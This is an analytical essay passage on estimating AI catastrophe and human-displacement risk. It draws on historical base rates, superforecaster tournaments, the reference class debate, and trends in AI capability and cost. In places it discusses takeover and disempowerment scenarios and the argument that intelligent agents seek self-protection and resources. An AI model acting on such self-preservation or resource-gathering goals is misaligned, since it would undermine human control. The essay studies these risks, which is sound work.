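Steinhardt also counted 11 disasters since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Deadlier disasters were rarer, roughly in proportion to the share of people they killed, so the chance of one that kills 10% is about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years.

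He then adds 10 percentage points for AI, based on his judgement, to the 5% he got from counting, which brings the total to 15%. No new technology directly caused any of the 11 disasters, which is a reason to expect AI to add little risk. But AI shares properties with things that did cause them. It can copy itself, as a disease does, and AI systems could learn to coordinate in large groups, as armies do.

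This uses history more carefully than asking whether technology in general has been safe, because it looks for the features that made past disasters deadly. But it does not turn those features into a number, so someone could accept all of his comparisons and raise their probability estimate by 2 points or by 30.

### Why sceptical forecasters give low figures

People with good forecasting records tend to give AI a much lower chance of causing extinction than AI experts do. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.38% by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

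The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI for eight weeks of reading and debate. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which people were alive and prosperous but powerless would not have counted.

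The two groups started from different base rates. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group observed that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals. The project's full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that both groups thought extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

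Sceptics also thought extinction would require a long chain of events. If five things have to happen, and each has a 25% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 0.1%, close to the sceptics' median. But a similar calculation can make survival look unlikely. If people need five safeguards to hold, and each has a 75% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 24%. The result depends on whether the forecaster lists the steps to disaster or the steps to safety, and on whether there are other routes to either.

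The sceptics expected AI to become very capable. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they expected that some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve slowly and businesses would take a long time to adopt new systems. They also saw no strong reason to think that AI would develop goals that required killing everyone.

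Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, although three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore mostly reflects how slowly they expected things to change and how hard they thought it would be to kill everyone, rather than a prediction that people will stay in control indefinitely.

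Forecasts that assumed slow change have so far underestimated progress in AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the advances in AI that later occurred, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*. Experts also expected slower progress than occurred, but they were closer, at 24.6%. This is a reason to distrust the sceptics' dates, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because a forecaster can be wrong about how soon AI will pass a test and still be right that AI won't cause extinction.

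### Duvenaud's 70 to 80%

In the interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and compares people to the landed aristocracy, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By this he means that almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if some people are still alive in some form. His figure therefore covers much more than extinction and is not directly comparable with the sceptics' 0.12%.

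Duvenaud's argument is causal, and he did not count past cases to get this number. He relies on the competitive pressure that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. He says that by default something more competitive replaces us, and that it probably cares about growth but nothing we would find important.

Most of his estimate also depends on what he values. When Wiblin asks how it would change if he thought a world of flourishing, competing AI systems was good, Duvenaud lowers it to 5–10%, which is the risk that one stable power takes over and permanently imposes the wrong values. So roughly nine-tenths of his figure concerns futures that he considers terrible but someone else might welcome, and historical frequencies can't settle that disagreement.

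Duvenaud does appeal to history when he says that every animal has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die. Over a long enough period this is nearly always true, but it is weak evidence about any particular century. Steinhardt puts the background rate at about one extinction per species per million years, which gives a species less than a 0.01% chance of extinction over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100. For that chance to reach 70%, the annual risk would have to be about 16,000 times higher. AI might raise it that much, but the reason to think so would have to come from Duvenaud's argument about competition, not from the record of other animals.

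He describes himself as an amateur in history and economics, and hopes that specialists will improve on his analysis. To test such forecasts, he and several colleagues, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, have been trying to train a language model only on text written before 1930. They would ask it to predict the headlines of 1940, compare its answers with what happened, and improve the method before using it to predict the future.

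## Which cases resemble AI, and how much weight they can bear

The sceptics and concerned experts who debated AI for eight weeks disagreed partly because the sceptics started by comparing it with slow historical change, while the concerned experts started by comparing it with the arrival of humans among other animals. Neither comparison is obviously wrong, and counting more cases would not show which to use.

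### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Everything belongs to many classes, and the same outcome can be common in some of them and rare in others. Suppose a 45-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons wants to know her chance of reaching 80. Her chance looks poor if she is classed with smokers and good if she is classed with marathon runners. Narrowing the class to people exactly like her would remove the conflict but leave her as its only member.

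The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this problem affects other useful accounts of probability, not only the view that a probability is a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as reasonable belief still has to decide which facts about the woman should shape the belief. Hájek responds by treating every probability as conditional. The woman has one chance of reaching 80 given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons, and these don't conflict because she has no unconditional chance. He concedes that this doesn't settle the practical question of which one she should use to plan.

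*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the problem is easier for anyone who makes many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check whether about 5% of the customers it gave a 5% chance of dying actually died. It can repeat the check for smokers and for runners, and correct its predictions where they are wrong. But the paper accepts that statistics alone can't determine the right probability for a single case, and humanity's encounter with AI is a single case.

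### Arguments about the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of past cases while helping to write a textbook at the Hebrew University, according to his account in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting: an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023). He asked each member of the team to write down when they would finish, and every answer was between a year and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar groups had done. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team eventually finished the book after eight years.

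In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished the inside view, which builds a forecast from the plan for the case at hand, from the outside view, which ignores most details of the case and uses the statistics of similar ones. They argued that the outside view is usually more realistic if people apply both equally well. In an article for McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the expert's figures a fluke, and he did not think his textbook project proved the argument. He claimed only that a properly chosen class of cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

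Choosing the right class was easy for the textbook, and it is fairly easy for large building projects. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected a database of them, which planners have used to adjust estimates for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail line, according to *The outside view*, a chapter on forecasting. For harder cases, Kahneman suggested trying several classes. If they give similar forecasts, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. The classes people propose for AI give forecasts that differ about as much as they could.

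Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, thinks people often use the outside view to avoid thinking further. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he accepts the experiments behind it. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and they reported having done the same with earlier essays. The past is an excellent guide in this case because each new essay is so similar to the earlier ones. He denies that AI is similar in this way to anything before it.

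To show what happens when cases don't come from a common source, Yudkowsky lists the reference classes that people had proposed for self-improving AI. One commenter had put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. The economist Robin Hanson put it among rare jumps in the rate of growth. By his figures, the population of hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. He extrapolated from these jumps that the economy could double every week or two in the next era. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would contain only the origin of life and the start of human design, and he would conclude from it that expecting things to go on much as before is far too cautious. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis" and suspects that people pick the class that supports what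 they already believe.

Someone who accepts Hanson's reference class must still choose which jump in growth rate to use. The jumps in his list, including an earlier one from animal brains to human hunters, range from 57-fold to 267-fold. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by these factors gives a new doubling time of three to 14 weeks.

Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions. Hanson replied in the comments that he had debated the subject at length and never tried to end the conversation. He also said that causal arguments depend on abstractions too, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should ask how well those have worked in the past. This is a good reply because, although the essay experiments don't show that counting works for AI, nothing comparable shows that causal reasoning about AI works either.

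Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objects to the phrase "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he lists things people call by that name, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only 20% of uses involve a reference class, and thinks the others benefit from a good reputation they don't deserve. He accepts both reference classes and analogies, but wants people to say which they are using. He defines an analogy as like a reference class but with lower standards, because the sample can be small and the similarity weak.

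By that definition, the 271 census occupations and the 26,561 listed companies are reference classes, though it is doubtful whether AI belongs in either. The draft horse and the British aristocracy are analogies.

Freitas-Groff defends his calculation against both of Yudkowsky's complaints. He says reference classes should start a discussion rather than end it. He finds the charge of reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and a forecaster can at least see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. He also argues that past cases can test causal theories. For example, one common argument holds that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reason to protect itself and gather resources. If that is true of intelligence in general, we should see signs of it in intelligent animals.

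His defence works best when the classes lead to a discussion of causes. Comparing horses with occupations helps to explain why horses fared so much worse, but it is not very useful for finding the right percentage.

### The features that decided each case

The table compares the cases on six features that seem to have mattered. The last row gives the position of people facing AI at the end of 2026.

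| Case | How general the substitute was | Other work for the displaced | Property | Political power | Who controlled their numbers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American draft horses | General by the early 1940s | Almost none | None | None | Owners, who stopped breeding them | 15 years in cities, about 40 on farms |
| Automated occupations | Narrow | Usually some, often worse paid | Little | Varied | Workers and employers | 24 years for hand-weavers' pay to fall by two-thirds, 59 for AT&T to replace its operators |
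| Listed firms | Often complete, since a rival could sell everything the firm sold | Yes, for staff and equipment | Yes, but creditors could take it | Some, through lobbying | Investors | Half gone in about ten years |
| British aristocrats | Partial, since industry outgrew land but did not replace it | Yes, in business and finance | Land and investments | Great at first | Themselves | About a century |
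| Large prehistoric animals | No substitute: humans hunted them and took their habitat | None | None | None | Their own breeding, until deaths outpaced it | Thousands of years overall, faster in some places |
| People facing AI | Broad in computer work, *unknown* in physical work | Plenty now, *unknown* if AI becomes general | Yes, very unequally | Yes in democracies, *unknown* how lasting | Themselves | *Unknown* |

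No past case combines a general substitute with a displaced group that owned property and could vote. Horses faced a general substitute but owned nothing. Telephone operators had some of the protections people have now, but the machine that replaced them did only one task.

Anyone who picks six features after seeing five outcomes will find some pattern that fits, so a table like this is weak evidence that any one feature mattered. Cases in which one feature changed while most others stayed the same are better evidence. Horses are the best example. They had no property, no votes and no control over their breeding in either 1850 or 1930, but railways increased the demand for them and tractors ended it. The main difference was how much of a horse's work the machine could do. Similarly, British hand-weavers prospered when machines took over spinning, then became poor as machines and new entrants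 crowded into weaving.

For property, the useful comparison is between British and Russian aristocrats. Both owned a great deal of land, but British peers mostly stayed rich while Russian nobles lost their estates. Ownership protected them only while the state enforced their claims.

AI's generality matters mostly for whether wages fall below subsistence. Property and votes affect whether people could live without wages and whether they keep political control.

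### How general and cheap AI is now

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) gives figures on how much of Anthropic's own research its model Claude does. The figures use a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from work done without AI to work that AI does entirely alone. Just below the top of the scale, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

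In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely alone. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

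The change was very quick, taking six months, and it happened in highly paid work that needs long training. But Claude was rating itself, and this work suits AI unusually well because it is mostly code and documents and the people doing it build AI for a living. The figures also describe only one company, so they are weaker evidence about other companies than about what AI can do in this one.

The length of tasks AI can handle shows a similar pattern. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026 the evaluator METR had found that a later model could work for at least 16 hours, 240 times as long. METR added that this was near the limit of what its tests could measure.

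These tests favour tasks with answers that someone can check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI could master the checkable part of a job and leave the rest to a person, as early tractors took over ploughing and left horses the other work.

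Claude has improved at choosing what to do next in a research project, which is a fairly open-ended task. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The comparison may overstate Claude's ability, since researchers are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments. AI can also get better at both kinds of task while the gap between them widens.

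The cost of AI is falling even faster than its abilities are spreading. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, the economist David Roodman estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that AI's costs are falling four times as fast as those of DNA sequencing did and 54 times as fast as those of electricity did in the century to 1973.

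Their best-known example is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for AI to get 75% right. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the decline at roughly 725-fold. That is much faster than the average decline of 13-fold a year, which amounts to about 47-fold over 18 months.

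The use of horses depended on whether their work was worth more than their upkeep. The upkeep of an AI system that does a fixed task is falling quickly, while the cost of feeding and housing a person is not. If AI could do all of a worker's job and its cost fell 13-fold a year, a worker who cost a tenth as much as AI this year would cost more than AI next year. But the price of a test answer is only part of the cost of replacing someone, which also includes reorganising the business and checking the results.

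AI systems are also easy to multiply. An Epoch AI report estimates that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves (cited in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models rather than the most capable ones. Even so, companies can copy an AI model as fast as they can find computers to run it, whereas tractor makers needed decades to build enough machines to replace the country's horses.

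Physical work is the largest gap in this evidence. Roodman's estimate uses five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which requires a body. A system that can plan a patient's treatment but can't lift the patient is only a narrow substitute for a nurse. We also can't infer much about the cost of robots from software prices, because robots need motors, metal and repairs, and there is no reason to expect those costs to fall 13-fold a year. The table therefore lists physical work as unknown.

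### Three faults in the counting

A base rate calculated from well-known cases of displacement will be too high, because people remember cases that ended badly. Suppose 100 groups faced a strong new competitor and ten lost their role, so the true rate is 10%. If historians wrote about nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, a reader who counted the published cases would find nine out of 18, or 50%.

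Cattle also lost their work pulling ploughs and carts, but hardly anyone uses them as a warning, because people kept breeding them for beef and milk. Researchers can avoid this bias by listing the cases before looking at the outcomes. Bessen did this by starting from the 1950 census, and Daepp and colleagues did it by following every company in their database.

Cases may also depend on each other. Tractors replaced horses, mules and, where farmers still used them, oxen. These are closer to one case than three, because the same invention replaced all of them. How they are counted changes the result of Freitas-Groff's formula for *k* outcomes in *n* cases, (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). One displacement in one case gives 75%, and three in three give 87.5%.

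Counting related cases as independent also makes the optimists' record look longer than it is. If the 18 harmless waves of mechanisation all came from three inventions, such as steam, electricity and the computer, the rule of thumb gives a 1 in 5 chance of permanent mass unemployment from the next one, rather than 1 in 20. Company failures can be related too. The 120 or so tractor makers that left the business in the early 1920s faced the same slump and the same price war, so they are not 120 independent pieces of evidence about competition.

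A reference class with only one member is the hardest problem to fix. Humans are the only species known to have driven large numbers of others to extinction, and nothing apart from AI has threatened to become a general substitute for people. A single case is still some evidence, but a frequency calculated from it can only be 0 or 100%. Widening the class gives a more moderate number by adding members that may not belong. For example, Freitas-Groff got from 50% to 6.25% by including the other great apes.

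*Base Rates and Reference Classes* suggests another approach for events that have never happened, which is to set the starting probability using a broader class. If a forecaster gives the first case a chance of 1 in *m*, a natural extension of the rule of thumb gives

$$\frac{1}{n+m}$$

after *n* cases in which the event did not occur. With *m* = 20, the chance is 5% at first and 2.6% after 18 cases. This avoids starting everything at 50%. But a forecaster who thinks no earlier machine was a general substitute has an *n* of zero, and gets back exactly the 1 in *m* that went in.

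### What happens when the weights change

The textbook chapter also recommends averaging over many ways of constructing a class, so that no single choice dominates. It is worth trying this on horses, occupations and firms over fifty years. Horses are a single case that ended in displacement, so their rate is 100%. About 2% of occupations disappeared because of automation or obsolete technology. For firms the rate is about 24% if only bankruptcies and liquidations count, and about 90% if every disappearance does. If *w* is the weight on each class and *r* is its rate, the average is

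$$P = w_{\text{horses}}\,r_{\text{horses}} + w_{\text{occupations}}\,r_{\text{occupations}} + w_{\text{firms}}\,r_{\text{firms}}$$

| Weights on horses, occupations and firms | Result with firms at 24% | Result with firms at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 42% | 64% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 83% | 89% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 14% | 21% |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 3% | 4% |
| In proportion to the number of cases | 24% | 89% |

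The estimate ranges from 3% to 89% depending on how the same historical cases are weighted. Moving ten percentage points of weight from occupations to horses raises it by almost ten points. Weighting by the number of cases is less objective than it sounds, because it just reproduces the rate for firms: there are 26,561 firms, compared with 271 occupations and one collapse of the draft horse population.

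Averaging the odds instead, as Freitas-Groff does for his geometric means, would make the average 100% if horses had even a tiny weight, because the odds of something certain are infinite. He replaces such values with the next most extreme one. Doing that here would give horses the same 24% as bankrupt firms and lower the equally weighted answer from 42% to 11%.

None of these percentages is the probability of a specific outcome. The average mixes animals that lost their work, job titles that disappeared from the census and companies that went bankrupt. None of these is an outcome for humanity, such as relative decline or a loss of political control. If someone presents a number like this, the weights given to the cases deserve more attention than the rates.

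A weight on horses makes more sense as part of a conditional probability, in Hájek's manner. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of becoming a general substitute within fifty years. The forecaster thinks most people's wages would then have a 40% chance of falling below subsistence, compared with 2% if AI stays narrow. The total is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.248$$

or about 25%. If the chance of a general substitute were only 20%, the total would be just under 10%. These inputs are invented, and the 40% is especially hard to estimate because no past case fits it. But each number now answers a definite question, and new evidence can change it. Better robots would be a reason to raise the 60%. It is much harder to say what evidence should change the weight on horses from 10% to 30%.

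### How forecasts of AI have done so far

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

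Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person three hours, but it reached that level in April.

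The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

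It is less clear that historical comparisons caused the low forecasts, since nobody in these surveys counted past cases such as horses or firms. Todd says his forecasts were low mainly because AI had started improving faster in 2024 and he could not tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. They follow a kind of curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting something more like 10% to 12%. These mistakes in extending a trend count against the general assumption that things change slowly, which the sceptical forecasters shared, but they don't directly test any of the reference classes.

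Detailed causal scenarios have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. This is a good result for such a bold forecast and gives some support to Yudkowsky's preference for causal reasoning. But it is one scenario, and it may get attention partly because it did well. Most high-profile predictions have done worse. Of the five that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved by August 2026, only one had come true.

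The forecast that came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was about capability. Two of the four that failed, that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, were about social effects. Once AI has the capability, those effects still require somebody to build a product, employers to reorganise around it, and customers and regulators to accept it. AT&T took about sixty years to do this with the mechanical switch.

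Forecasts of small social effects have been right so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in output or employment by now, and he finds none, although young workers in exposed occupations may already be doing worse. Revenue is the only subject on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic, and it depends on how much people use AI as well as on what AI can do.

On this record, anyone who assumed slow change should expect AI to become a general substitute sooner, but has less reason so far to revise their forecast of how quickly wages will respond. Still, 18 months is a very short test of a forecast about displacement. A forecaster in 1915 who predicted that American farms would have about as many horses and mules 18 months later would have been right.
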